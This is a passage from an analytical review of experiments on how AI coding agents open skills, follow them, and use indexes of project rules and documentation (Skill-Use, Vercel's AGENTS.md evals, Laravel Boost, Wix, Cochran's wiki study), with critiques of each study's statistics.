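Models differed in both how often they opened the skill and how closely they followed it when run in Codex rather than Claude Code. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi opened it about twice as often in Codex, while Opus 4.7's rate of opening it fell from 96.6% to 83.6%. GPT-5.5 still opened the skill nearly every time but followed it less closely, and Qwen's compliance roughly halved. Han and colleagues conclude that skill use depends on the combination of model and harness, and their results support this well.

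It is less clear why the harness matters so much. In Claude Code, the agent loads a skill by calling a special tool, whereas in Codex it opens the file as it would any other. Models from other vendors may have had more practice at opening files than at calling that tool. The turn limit also differed, at 120 in Claude Code and 80 in Codex. Faults in the connection between model and harness can also affect the results. Han and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini models because their gateway altered the skill tool's definition so that Gemini could not call it. If the models had been included, their low opening rates would have looked like very poor judgement.

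### What happens without the decision to open

Han and colleagues separated opening a skill from following it by running pairs of Codex sessions on the same task with the same model. One session showed the agent the skill's name, description and path, and the other put the whole document into the initial instructions. Preloading raised SU mostly for models that rarely opened skills, and barely changed it for models that already opened nearly all of them. The definition of Trigger fits preloaded sessions awkwardly, because the agent doesn't need to retrieve text it already has. SU was nearly the same in the pairs where both sessions counted as triggered, which is the more informative comparison. Preloading therefore helps mainly because the agent no longer has to decide whether to open the skill, and it does little to make the agent follow the procedure better.

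*The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, run on Skill-Use in a harness built around a command shell. When the model was only told about the skills, it opened one on 2 of 175 tasks. When the harness forced its first action to be reading whichever skill it picked, its score for opening the right one rose to 0.834. The model could evidently identify the right skill, but it rarely opened one unless forced to.

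Opening more skills doesn't always produce better work, though. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies one or more skills written for each task. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, opened at least one of these skills in 62% of runs and all of them in 49%. Telling it to load them all raised its success rate from 51.2% to 55.4%. The same instruction raised Qwen3.5's success rate from 31.6% to 41.2% in Alibaba's own harness. Kimi K2.5, in the Terminus-2 harness, already opened a skill in 86% of runs, and the instruction made almost no difference to its success rate (38.9% without, 38.5% with).

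Liu, Ji and colleagues say Kimi opened skills readily because of the harness. They changed the model and harness together, so their data can't establish this, but the explanation is consistent with Skill-Use, in which the newer Kimi-K2.6 opened skills in 34% of runs in one harness and 71% in the other.

### Missed skills and wrong skills

An agent with many skills might open the wrong one, or it might open none. Han and colleagues tested this in Claude Code with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, one of them relevant and the rest drawn at random. Performance dropped between 1 skill and 10, especially for the weaker models, and then barely changed. In nearly all the failures with larger libraries, the agent opened no skill. Agents chose a wrong skill in only a few percent of runs, mostly one with a broad description, such as "test-driven-development" or "software-architecture".

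The levelling-off after ten skills probably does not hold for much larger collections. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 82 SkillsBench tasks, adding up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the ones each task needed. The agents opened 73.6% of the needed skills with no additions, 68.2% with 10, 53.3% with 100 and 27.4% with 1,000. The share of runs in which the agent opened nothing rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Even with 1,000 additions, agents opened an unneeded skill in only about 7% of runs. The two experiments used different models and harnesses, but in both, agents failed by opening too little.

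Part of the trouble is that the agent has to choose skills while doing the task. When Liu, Chen and Zhang gave the same models the same list with 1,000 additions and asked them only to choose, the models named 73.9% of the needed skills, down from 98.4% with no additions. That drop was far smaller than the one for agents doing the task. In one run on an adaptive cruise control task, GLM-5 wrote that it would first load three skills and named all three correctly, but it opened only one and failed the task.

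A team that looks only at finished work may never notice that an agent is leaving needed skills unopened. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the needed skills with no additions and 30.9% with 1,000, but measured task success fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The model was strong enough to solve most of these tasks some other way. That is reassuring when a skill exists to help the agent finish, but not when it holds a rule like the append-only one, which protects something the task's tests never check.

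### Opening skills that do not apply

The agent also has to leave a skill closed when it doesn't apply. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resemble a skill's subject but don't need its procedure, such as a release note for a project written in Go. They ran six models on these tasks in Claude Code and counted how often each left the skill closed. This avoidance score had a negative rank correlation with SU, so the models that used skills best tended to be worse at leaving them closed when they didn't apply.

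The evidence for this ranking is thin because the six models behaved differently on only 9 of the 53 tasks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill needlessly on seven of those nine, and GLM-5.1 did so on two. All six models opened it on some of the other tasks, mostly when the request was for a document on the skill's topic.

Han and colleagues infer that whether an agent opens a skill and how it behaves after opening it depend on separate judgements. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the models differ in how readily they open skills. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 open a skill at a slight hint of relevance and GLM-5.1 does so only at a strong one, the first two will score higher when the skill applies and lower when it doesn't, even if all three are equally good at telling when it applies. In that case, part of the 97% in Claude Code would reflect a tendency to open skills rather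 than an ability to recognise relevant ones.

An agent that opens files readily may still be preferable, because opening one it doesn't need usually does little harm. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) compares runs on 199 tasks with no skill, with the right skill and with a plausible but unsuitable one. On 169 tasks the unsuitable skill left correctness unchanged and only added tokens and time. It turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 12 tasks, and the harm persisted on 6 of those when the researchers reran them. The right skill also only added tokens and time on 142 tasks, so opening the correct file often doesn't help either.

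Liu, Ji and colleagues removed the purpose-written skills and let the agents search a collection of about 34,000 general ones. Claude opened a skill in only 16% of runs and succeeded in 38.4%, three points above its rate with no skills. Kimi and Qwen scored one or two points below their rates with no skills. The researchers take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, but with 84 tasks and three runs of each, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

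Agents sometimes have good reason not to open a skill. In a small test in *mimeo* (2026), which turns the public writings of well-known researchers into skills, an agent opened the installed skill in 5 of 16 runs. It never opened the one built from Richard Sutton's work. *mimeo* points out that a description of his research agenda has no obvious bearing on a code review. The agent's answers covered the expected points about as well as when the harness loaded the profile every time.

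### Following a skill halfway

Han and colleagues took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill and paired each with a run of the same model on the same task with no skills installed. They grouped the pairs by SU and compared how much of the task the agent completed. The agent completed more with the skill than without it when SU was above about 0.5, and less when SU was below that, meaning it had followed the skill badly.

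They explain this by saying that the early steps of a procedure commit an agent to the later ones. An agent that adopts a skill's tools and file format but abandons the steps halfway produces something that doesn't meet the skill's specification or resemble what it would have made without the skill. In the migration example, an agent might start the new script with the project's generator, skip the step that fills in the column change, and leave migration 43 empty.

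This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because Han and colleagues sorted the runs by compliance, which depends on how each run went. A run that fails for an unrelated reason, such as running out of time, will show both low compliance and an incomplete task, while the paired run without the skill may not hit the same problem. Some of the apparent harm at compliance below 0.5 would therefore appear even if skills were harmless. A better test would randomly assign agents a whole procedure or a truncated one.

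Other work does find that agents misuse skills after opening them. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) sorts failures by type and reports that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases that had skills. Often the guidance was sensible, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition. The paper therefore warns against blaming a skill's content whenever a run with the skill fails.

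### Tasks that need several skills

When a task needs several skills, the chance that an agent opens all of them shrinks quickly with the number needed, as Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Roulette*. If the openings are independent, their probabilities multiply, as they do for keeping every rule in a list. An agent with a 0.6 chance of opening each of four skills has a $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$ chance of opening them all. At 0.5 each, the chance is about 0.06. To have a 95% chance of opening all four, the agent would need to open each one almost 99% of the time.

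The formula assumes that the openings are independent, and Lee and colleagues note that dependencies between them, or a chance to recover from a miss, would change the result. In SkillsBench, the openings seem strongly dependent. Opus 4.6 opened at least one of a task's skills in 62% of runs and all of them in 49%. Each task needs between one and seven skills, about two and a half on average. If the agent had opened each skill independently at a single fixed rate, and still opened at least one in 62% of runs, it would have opened all of them in only about 16%. An agent that opens any of its skills seems to open most of them. Some of this clustering may come from the tasks, since some requests call more obviously for skills than others.

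Agents are also less likely to open each skill they need when a task requires more of them. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's experiment, with no irrelevant skills added, agents opened 91.9% of the needed skills on tasks that required one and 58.8% on tasks that required four or more. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, the figures were 38.0% and 14.8%. A rate measured on single-skill tasks is therefore a poor input to the formula for a larger task. The drop makes the resulting estimate too high, the clustering makes it too low, and the two errors may not cancel.

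### A planned test with repeated trials

Most of these experiments run each task once or a few times, which is weak evidence of whether an agent that opened a skill once will open it again. *Skill Roulette*, a registered report by Lee and colleagues, describes a plan to test this by repeating identical trials, 20,400 in all. They fixed the comparisons before collecting data and have not yet published results.

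The trials will use two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Both models are newer than any in Skill-Use. The agent works on a small JavaScript web server, with one relevant skill and, by default, three irrelevant ones. A skill counts as opened when a tool call returns at least part of its text, whether through a skill tool or an ordinary file read, so the measure is the same in every harness.

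Before the main trials, each of the four tasks has to pass a check in Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. The agent must open the relevant skill in 60 trials out of 60. Without this check, a low rate later on could simply mean that the skill and the task were a poor match. The number 60 comes from a short calculation. If the true opening rate were 95%, the chance of 60 openings in a row would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

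and any lower rate would make such a streak even less likely. Sixty trials without a miss are therefore strong evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the true rate is above 95%. Fifty-nine would just be enough. Ten in a row would support only a rate above 74%, so a developer who tries a new skill ten times and sees it open every time has learned less than it seems.

The guarantee weakens if the researchers need several attempts, because each time they reword a failing task or skill and test it again, a mediocre pairing gets another chance to pass by luck. They will report the failed checks and run 60 fresh trials on each pairing that passes. Even at a 95% rate, an agent that needs to open a chain of four skills would open all four only 81% of the time, if the openings are independent.

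Three of the planned comparisons examine how often agents fail to open skills they need or open ones they don't. One puts all four tasks into a single request and records how often the agent opens all four skills, which will test the multiplication. Another adds increasingly strong instructions, from "Use skills where relevant" to an order to use a named skill. It repeats them with the relevant skill missing to see whether stronger instructions also make agents open skills that don't apply. A third compares collections of 1, 6, 14 and 140 skills.

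Each of these conditions gets only 10 trials per task, model and harness, except the combined request, which gets 40 per model and harness. With 10 trials on each side, the test can detect a difference only if the observed rates are at least 40 percentage points apart. Any single comparison would very likely miss the effect of an instruction that raised the rate of opening from 50% to 70%. The study will also not show whether agents follow the skills they open, because the skills contain only generic instructions with no procedure for the task.

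## What changes when the agent is shown an index of rules

An index gives an agent more information than a skill's description does. It lists each available file with the topic or part of the project it covers, and leaves the full text on disk. In January 2026 Vercel reported that its agent passed every test task with such an index and at most 79% with a skill. Laravel, which makes another web framework, built an index for teams' own rules after agents kept skipping the folder that held them.

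### Vercel's comparison

Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for web applications. Version 16 introduced functions, such as `forbidden()`, that were not in the training data of the models of the time, and agents working from memory wrote incorrect code or used older patterns. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares four configurations. The agent had no documentation in the first and had the documentation packaged as a skill in the second. The third kept the skill and added an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it. The fourth replaced the skill with a folder of documentation called `.next-docs` and an index of that folder in AGENTS.md.

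| Configuration | Code builds | Passes style checks | Passes tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill and instruction | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The skill alone did not raise the overall pass rate. In 56% of cases the agent never invoked it, a rate well within the range Han and colleagues later measured on other tasks. With the instruction, the agent invoked the skill more than 95% of the time.

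The wording of the instruction mattered too. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, modelled its code on the patterns there and overlooked what the project needed. It did better when told to explore the project before invoking the skill. One task required `'use cache'`, which marks code whose results Next.js should store and reuse. The agent wrote the page correctly under both wordings, but it made the necessary change to the project's settings file only when told to explore first. Vercel called the approach brittle because of this effect, but it gives no pass rates for the two wordings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

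Each line of the index lists a folder and its files, as in `01-getting-started:{01-installation.mdx,...}`. The first version was about 40 KB, which is over Codex's default limit for all AGENTS.md files combined. Vercel compressed it to 8 KB, and the agent still passed every task. The index also includes an instruction to "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", which means the agent should look things up rather than rely on what it learned in training.

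### What nineteen tasks can show

Vercel reports percentages but not the number of tasks. The smallest number consistent with the percentages is 19, since 10 out of 19 rounds to 53%, 15 out of 19 rounds to 79%, and every other figure in the table also matches a whole number of tasks out of 19. The Next.js developers' notes on the code that generates the index support this count, since they list 19 tasks, all passed. Judging by names such as "avoid-getserversideprops", some of these tasks seem to concern old habits more than new functions, so the agent may not have needed new documentation for every task.

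Vercel suspects that an unused skill distracts the agent. Its evidence is that the share of tasks that passed the tests fell from 63% to 58% when the skill was present, a difference of one task out of 19.

Fisher's exact test (two-sided) gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the configuration made no difference. That probability is about 0.001 for the index versus no documentation (19 passes to 10), about 0.10 for the index versus the skill with an instruction (19 to 15), and about 0.17 for that skill versus no documentation (15 to 10).

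Fisher's test treats the two groups of tasks as separate, but Vercel used the same tasks throughout, so a paired comparison suits the data better. The agent with the index passed everything, so there must be four tasks that it passed and the agent with the skill and instruction failed, and none the other way round. If each of the four were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four favouring the same configuration would be

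$$2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125.$$

The same calculation for the nine tasks that separate the index from no documentation gives 0.004, so there is good evidence that the index beats having no documentation. The evidence that it beats a skill the agent is told to use is weak.

Vercel says it used retries to rule out variation in the model's output, but does not explain how it combined the results. If one success in several attempts counted as a pass, the 100% score overstates how reliably the agent succeeded. Vercel also doesn't name the model or the harness, both of which strongly affect how often agents open skills. It was testing its own framework, on tasks it wrote and then revised during the work. Vercel had expected skills to do better, so it probably didn't deliberately favour the index, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

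Vercel also tested the index and the "prefer retrieval" instruction only together. Running the same tasks with neither, then only the index, then only the instruction, and then both would separate their effects.

### The decision that remains

Vercel gives three reasons for the result. With an index in AGENTS.md, the agent never has to decide whether to look something up. The index is in the context at every turn, whereas a skill loads only when the agent invokes it. The agent also doesn't have to choose whether to read the documentation or explore the project first.

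The first premise can explain only a small part of the gap between 79% and 100%, because the agent with the instruction was already invoking the skill almost every time. Let $w$ be the share of runs in which the agent consults the documentation, $s_0$ its chance of passing without it and $s_1$ its chance of passing with it. The overall pass rate is then

$$S = (1-w)\,s_0 + w\,s_1.$$

With the instruction, $w$ was at least 0.95 and $S$ was 0.79. Taking $s_0 = 0.53$ from the runs without documentation gives $s_1 \approx 0.80$. An agent that invoked the skill every time would have passed about 80% of the tasks, only one point more than Vercel measured. The remaining 20 points to 100% must come from somewhere else, perhaps chance, the added instruction or the agent finding the right page more often. The formula assumes the agent was no more likely to invoke the skill on easy tasks than on hard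 ones. For the skill without an instruction, where $w$ was 0.44, the formula gives a pass rate of 65%, about two tasks above the actual result.

The index still leaves the agent a decision, because it lists file names and the agent has to choose whether to open the files. When the Next.js developers later changed the instruction that comes with their index, they reported a case where agents had not opened them. They had asked agents to "Log every request to the console". Next.js 16 expects the code for this in a file called `proxy.ts`, while earlier versions used `middleware.ts`. The agents ignored the instruction to prefer retrieval and created `middleware.ts` from memory. That instruction is part of the index, so they presumably had the index in their context too. The developers replaced the instruction with a blunter one, which begins with "STOP" and includes a statement that what the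 agent remembers about Next.js is wrong for this project.

The request mentioned neither proxies nor middleware, so nothing in its wording matched an entry in the index, and an agent that thinks it already knows the answer has little reason to search the list. If a request mentions `forbidden()`, however, the agent can look for a file on that function. An index therefore tends to shift the agent from deciding whether to look anything up to deciding which file to read, but mainly when something in the task resembles an entry.

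The developers judged the old instruction ineffective. If it was just as ineffective on the 19 tasks in the original experiment, the index probably accounted for most of the improvement there. The file names may have helped even if the agent never opened the files, because a file named after a function shows that the function exists. Vercel could check this by counting how often the agent opened the listed files, but it does not report that figure.

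The second premise is true of the index but doesn't cleanly distinguish it from a skill, because a skill's description is normally in the context from the start too. They differ in that the index lists every topic in the documentation, while the agent learns from the description only that documentation is available.

As for the third, an agent with an index can still read the documentation too early or too late. The replacement instruction tells agents to search and read the documentation before any task, which resembles the order that worked worse with the skill. Perhaps the order matters less when the agent can pick out a single page. Vercel's experiment didn't test this, because it compared the two wordings only in the skill condition.

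### From the index to a folder

Vercel soon stopped using the 8 KB index in new projects. Since Next.js 16.2, released in March 2026, the framework has included its documentation. The AGENTS.md in a new project contains only a short instruction to find and read the relevant document in the bundled documentation before any Next.js work. In the release announcement, Next.js (2026) cites the 100% result to support this design, although that experiment used an index. Next.js still generates the index for versions 16.1 and earlier, according to its current guide for AI agents.

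The folder has its own index page, and its subfolders follow the structure of the documentation website. An agent can see what is there with one command, but it again has to decide whether to look.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports results from March 17, 2026 for twelve combinations of model and harness on 21 tasks, with and without an AGENTS.md that gives access to the bundled documentation. All twelve scored higher with the file, and the average rose from 64% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode went from 19% to 52%. MiniMax M2.7, also in OpenCode, rose only ten points, to 62%. These figures don't show whether the weaker models failed to open the documentation or failed to apply it.

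A footnote describes the second column as showing "additional evals that passed when agents had access to this documentation". This may mean that the developers reran only the tasks an agent had failed without AGENTS.md. If so, no score could have fallen, and some would have risen just because the agent had a second chance. The gains are large enough that the documentation probably helped, but the table can't show whether agents did worse on some tasks with it.

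With version 16.3, Next.js retired the skills that only supplied knowledge about the framework and kept those for work with many steps. A small test by the Next.js developers supports keeping them. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to convert an application to Partial Prefetching, a new way of loading parts of a page in advance. The agent met all six criteria with a skill, three with the bundled documentation and three with neither. It wrote a test of the existing behaviour, made the change and reran the test only when it had the skill. On a second conversion, it scored seven out of seven with the skill, six with the documentation and five with neither. The automatic judge had originally given the run with neither a seven, but the developers lowered the score after reading the transcript. They call the results directional because they haven't checked the other two scores this way and each score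 comes from a single run.

A team's rule differs from a documentation page or a procedure because an agent can break the rule without noticing. An agent that doesn't know `forbidden()` may see its code fail, which gives it a reason to look the function up, but an agent that edits migration 42 sees nothing go wrong. The Next.js results are therefore weak evidence of whether an index would lead an agent to such a rule.

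### Laravel's table of paths

Laravel is a PHP framework for web applications. Its Boost package sets up projects for coding agents and writes Laravel's guidelines into AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Teams added their own conventions to the same file, so the agent received migration rules even while it worked on the user interface. Laravel's *Semantic memory or just Markdown?* describes three attempts to fix this.

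The first was a search by meaning. Boost gave the agent one tool for recording a convention and another for finding it later. The developer deleted the search five days after building it. A mature application might have a few dozen short rule files, and a search by meaning needs embeddings of them all, which become stale if they aren't updated when a file changes. An agent can already list a folder and search its text. Laravel also calls the search ineffective at this scale, but gives no measurements.

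The second attempt stored the rules as plain files in `.ai/rules`. Each file listed the paths it applied to, and Boost told the agent to read relevant rules before planning or editing. Agents followed this instruction inconsistently, especially those using smaller models, and rewording it didn't help. According to Laravel, this was because the agent had to judge whether any rules were relevant before it knew which rules existed.

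The third attempt added a table that matches paths to rule files. Laravel News gives an example with two rows. One points an agent about to edit anything under `database/migrations` to `migrations.md`, and the other points an agent about to edit background jobs to `jobs.md`.

Suppose the project with migration 42 used this table, and its append-only rule was in `migrations.md`. The lookup has four steps:

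1. The agent identifies the file it is about to edit, which is migration 42 in `database/migrations`.
2. It compares that path with the patterns in the table and finds that the row for migrations matches.
3. It reads `.ai/rules/migrations.md`, the file named in that row.
4. It applies the rule while planning and editing, so it leaves migration 42 alone and writes migration 43.

The agent knows which file it intends to change, so it can find the relevant rules by comparing that file's path with the patterns in the index, which takes little judgment. Paths also work better than topics when a request is worded indirectly. If someone asks the agent to "fix the misspelt customer field" without mentioning databases or migrations, the agent can still find the right row once it decides to change migration 42. With a similar table, the agent that wanted to create `middleware.ts` could have found a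 row for that file name.

A harness can do the same matching itself, as Claude Code does with path-scoped rules, so the agent can't forget to do it. Laravel found that the 13 agents it supported loaded rules so differently that each would have needed its own implementation. All 13 read an instruction file, so the table works with all of them, but the model has to look up the rules itself.

The effect of an index depends largely on whether the agent's starting instructions include the index itself or only its path. Laravel describes the index as short enough to include in those instructions. According to Laravel News, Boost keeps it in a separate file, `.ai/rules/index.md`, and tells agents to check that file before they plan or edit. If the starting instructions contain only the path, the agent must first decide to open the file, and agents had skipped this kind of step before.

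Some rules don't belong to a single path. For example, a rule to store money as whole cents may matter in a data model, a form, a test and a migration. To find these rules, Boost tells the agent to also search the text of the rules folder. This search depends on the agent thinking to look for "money", so it brings back part of the problem the table was meant to solve.

An index can also go out of date. If someone adds a rule file and forgets to list it, an agent that relies on the index won't find it. Boost therefore gives the agent a tool that writes a new rule and rebuilds the index in the same operation. The index then matches the files, but a rule can still become wrong when the code changes, and Laravel has no check for that yet.

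Laravel reports that agents used the table more consistently than the earlier instruction. It calls this exploratory testing and gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The new design also changed the instruction from reading whatever is relevant to finding a matching row, and the more concrete wording might have helped by itself. Laravel still plans to compare loading every rule, the index alone, the folder with text search, and the index with text search, across several models and sizes of rule collection. It also cites a study in which an agent skipped the index and guessed the file paths.

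Vercel moved from an index to a folder and Laravel did the reverse, but the two choices may be compatible. Laravel reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team also recommends keeping a project's memory in a folder and telling the agent where it is. Laravel added the index because Boost has to work with more harnesses and with models that explore less on their own. The contents also differ. A model trained on Next.js code can partly predict what the Next.js documentation covers, but not that a particular team has a rule about money or old migrations. An index probably helps most when the model is weaker and the contents are harder to predict, though no one has tested this directly.

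### When the agent has only one source

*We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, by the website-building company Wix, compared documentation with curated skills. The agent had only one of them at a time, so it largely did not have to choose between them. It reached the documentation through llms.txt, a plain-text entry point for language models that works much like an index. Wix then ran the same tasks with improved documentation. Each task ran three times in each condition.

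The tasks fell into two groups. In one, the agent used Wix's command-line tool to build extensions such as dashboard pages and site widgets. Improving the documentation raised completion from 67% to 87% and cut token use by 35%. In the comparison with skills, completion was 85% with the improved documentation and 78% with the skills. In the other group, the agent wrote scripts that called Wix's web interfaces, and completion was 80% with either source. The agent finished 31% faster with the documentation but used 29% fewer tokens with the skills, because Wix's skill tools returned information in small pieces over many calls.

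The seven-point lead over skills could easily be chance. Wix doesn't say how many of the 250 runs were extension tasks, but even if all of them were, each condition would have had only about 83 runs. The standard error on the difference is therefore at least about 6 points.

The comparison also favoured the documentation. Wix improved it after studying where the agents had failed, adding details such as a missing method call and an installation step, but tested the skills unchanged. A fairer test would have improved the skills in the same way, or tried both on new tasks. The agents also judged their own success on each task, so an agent that wrongly believed it had finished would have raised the score.

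The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One skill told the agent to build a widget with a popular library, but the project's template was set up for Wix's own system. The agent built the widget, found that it didn't fit and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the improved documentation. Another skill's examples lacked an export declaration, so the code didn't build until the agent had tried several alternatives. When the skill matched the product, the agent used 30% to 50% fewer tokens than with the documentation.

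Wix also observed that agents with a skill followed it closely and were less likely to look for a simpler route when something unexpected came up. Several agents with the documentation found easier solutions because they had no prescribed method. This resembles the "invoke first" result at Vercel, where the agent copied the patterns in the documentation and missed the project's own settings. When an index makes lookup more reliable, it also makes an outdated rule more dangerous. If `migrations.md` still names a script generator that the team has replaced, an agent that follows the table will use the old generator, while one that skips the file may copy the current practice from recent migrations.

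## Whether selective loading saves cost without losing quality

An agent that loads only the files it needs usually costs less to run, and in most experiments its work is about as good. The savings range from nothing to more than 80% of the tokens, and they don't always come from where the designer expected. One researcher set out to measure the cost of loading a large index, but the agent never opened it.

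### An index the agent never opened

Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, studied a personal wiki of 709 Markdown pages that a language model keeps up to date. Its index was about 150 KB. If agents loaded the index for every question, as Cochran expected, a compact replacement would cut the cost of that step by about 99%.

In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 never loaded the index. It worked out from the question where the relevant page probably was and read that page directly, which Cochran calls self-routing. Because avoiding the index saves nothing for an agent that never loads it, Cochran made answer quality the main outcome and registered a prediction that cost would fall only where the harness itself put the index into the prompt.

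The main experiment compared four versions of the wiki. The text of the pages was identical in all four, and each version kept the changes made in the one before:

1. The original wiki, with its full index.
2. A log of recent activity moved out of the index into its own file, which shortened the index to about 132 KB.
3. A one-line summary added to the header of every page.
4. A search tool added, which takes keywords and returns a ranked list of titles and summaries.

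Agents used each version under three conditions. In the first they could only read files and, in version 4, run the search tool. In the second they could also search file names and contents. In the third the harness preloaded the index, or in version 4 only the search tool's results. With 40 questions and two runs of each combination, this made 960 runs. These are the average costs per answer:

| Condition | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 4 against 1 |
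|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | $0.71 | $0.77 | $0.60 | $0.50 | −30% |
| Free search | $0.76 | $0.81 | $0.69 | $0.50 | −34% |
| Preloaded | $1.11 | $1.03 | $1.06 | $0.47 | −58% |

The 58% saving came from replacing a 150 KB index in the prompt with a few search results in version 4. The other two savings contradict Cochran's prediction. The summaries brought the cost 16% below the original with reading only and 10% below it with free search, and the search tool produced the rest of the savings. Shortening the index saved nothing, since version 2 cost slightly more than the original in both conditions.

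Agents with version 4 seem to have gone more directly to the pages they needed. They cited 4.2 pages per answer instead of 6.1 and used 4.5 tool turns instead of 5.0. Cochran's harness did not log which files the agents opened, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

### Why fewer steps cost less

Opening a page or taking another step can cost more than it seems to, because the harness resends the whole context at every call and even cached text costs something each time. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that rereading cached context made up as much as 73% of the cost of real sessions in Claude Code and Codex. If an agent opens a page it doesn't need, that page adds to the cost of every later step, and any unnecessary step adds the cost of rereading the context so far.

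In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues examined, listing folders and searching files took about 43% of the agents' turns and 28% of the cost. The researchers then rearranged one collection of documents without changing the contents. Agents averaged 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had descriptive names and were in a single folder, compared with 7 to 16 when the files had random names and were in a folder tree ten levels deep.

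Self-routing therefore depends on the agent looking for something and being able to guess the file's name. Cochran told the agent what to find in each question, so skipping the index did little harm. But a developer might ask an agent to correct a column name in migration 42 without mentioning a rule. The agent could easily guess the path `.ai/rules/database.md`, but only if it suspected that the team had a rule about migrations. If it skipped the index, it might also miss the rule.

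### Quality in the wiki study

GPT-5 graded the answers without knowing which version had produced them, giving up to two points each for correctness, completeness, citations and concision. Averaged over the three conditions, version 4 scored 0.01 points higher than the original out of 8 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to +0.26). Cochran had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points, so version 4 counts as non-inferior.

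Version 4's total score combines gains in concision (0.14 points) and citations (0.05) with losses in correctness (0.09) and completeness (0.08). Its combined score for correctness and completeness was 0.18 lower than the original's, and the confidence interval excludes zero. It did worst against the original on questions that required gathering information from many pages, which fits with its answers citing fewer pages. In a software project, the equivalent mistake would be to open `database.md`, follow it, and miss a second rule in another file that also applies.

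Low agreement between graders makes this trade-off harder to judge. Cochran graded 144 of the answers and compared the scores with GPT-5's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.23. The plan called for revising the grading scheme and regrading every answer if kappa fell below 0.60. Cochran reported the failure but did not regrade.

The two graders gave identical correctness scores 85% of the time, but kappa was still low because nearly every answer got the same mark. They gave identical scores only 56% of the time for citations and 49% for concision. Version 4 therefore gained on the two least reliable scores and lost on the two more reliable ones, so I would trust its small loss in correctness more than the overall tie.

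Version 4 saved the most in the preloaded condition, but its effect on quality was least certain there. It scored 0.39 points lower than the original, with an interval from −1.01 to +0.19, so the data don't rule out a loss well beyond the non-inferiority margin. The comparison was also uneven, because agents with the original saw the whole catalogue, while agents with version 4 saw only what a keyword search had returned. Version 4 was non-inferior in each of the other two conditions. These results all come from one model, one wiki and one person's questions.

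### Coding tasks with all, some or none of the context

Coding agents seem to lose little from selective loading, partly because they gain little from context files at all. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that these files raised costs without a clear gain in success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) added a selective condition to that comparison. The agents worked with no context files, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a folder of files on separate topics and a hint to consult it. Khatri ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects, with three attempts at each task per condition, for a total of 288 graded runs.

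| Context | Claude Code: passed | Codex: passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences could easily be due to chance, and so could much larger ones. In Khatri's own simulation, the experiment detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Agents passed most tasks every time or failed them every time, which left little room for the context to affect the results.

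Khatri also read the near misses, where the code failed only a few tests. In one, the task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. Khatri found none that a missing fact about the project would explain.

In the selective condition, the topic files had the same text as AGENTS.md in one project but were about 10 and 18 times as long in the other two. Claude Code still wrote less new text to the cache with topic files than with no context on all 11 tasks where the two differed. Khatri attributes this to the short hint, which takes up less of the prompt than a full AGENTS.md. But that can't explain a saving over no context, where the prompt is even shorter. The agent probably read less while it worked, though the totals don't show what it skipped.

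The project with identical text gives the clearest sign that a rule changed the work. Its AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with AGENTS.md and 1.7 times with the topic file, and its working time fell by about 24% with either file. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks, and Codex showed no such change. Still, the result suggests that an agent can pick up a useful warning from a file it opens itself.

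Pass rates can't show whether selective loading makes agents miss rules. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measures this more directly by comparing how often agents do what a rule requires before and after someone adds it to a skill. Across four agents, the increase was 23 percentage points when the harness preloaded the skill and 12 when the agent had to load it, so about half of the rule's effect remained (confidence interval 28% to 75%). The loss depends on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same 19-point increase either way.

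### Collections too large to search or preload

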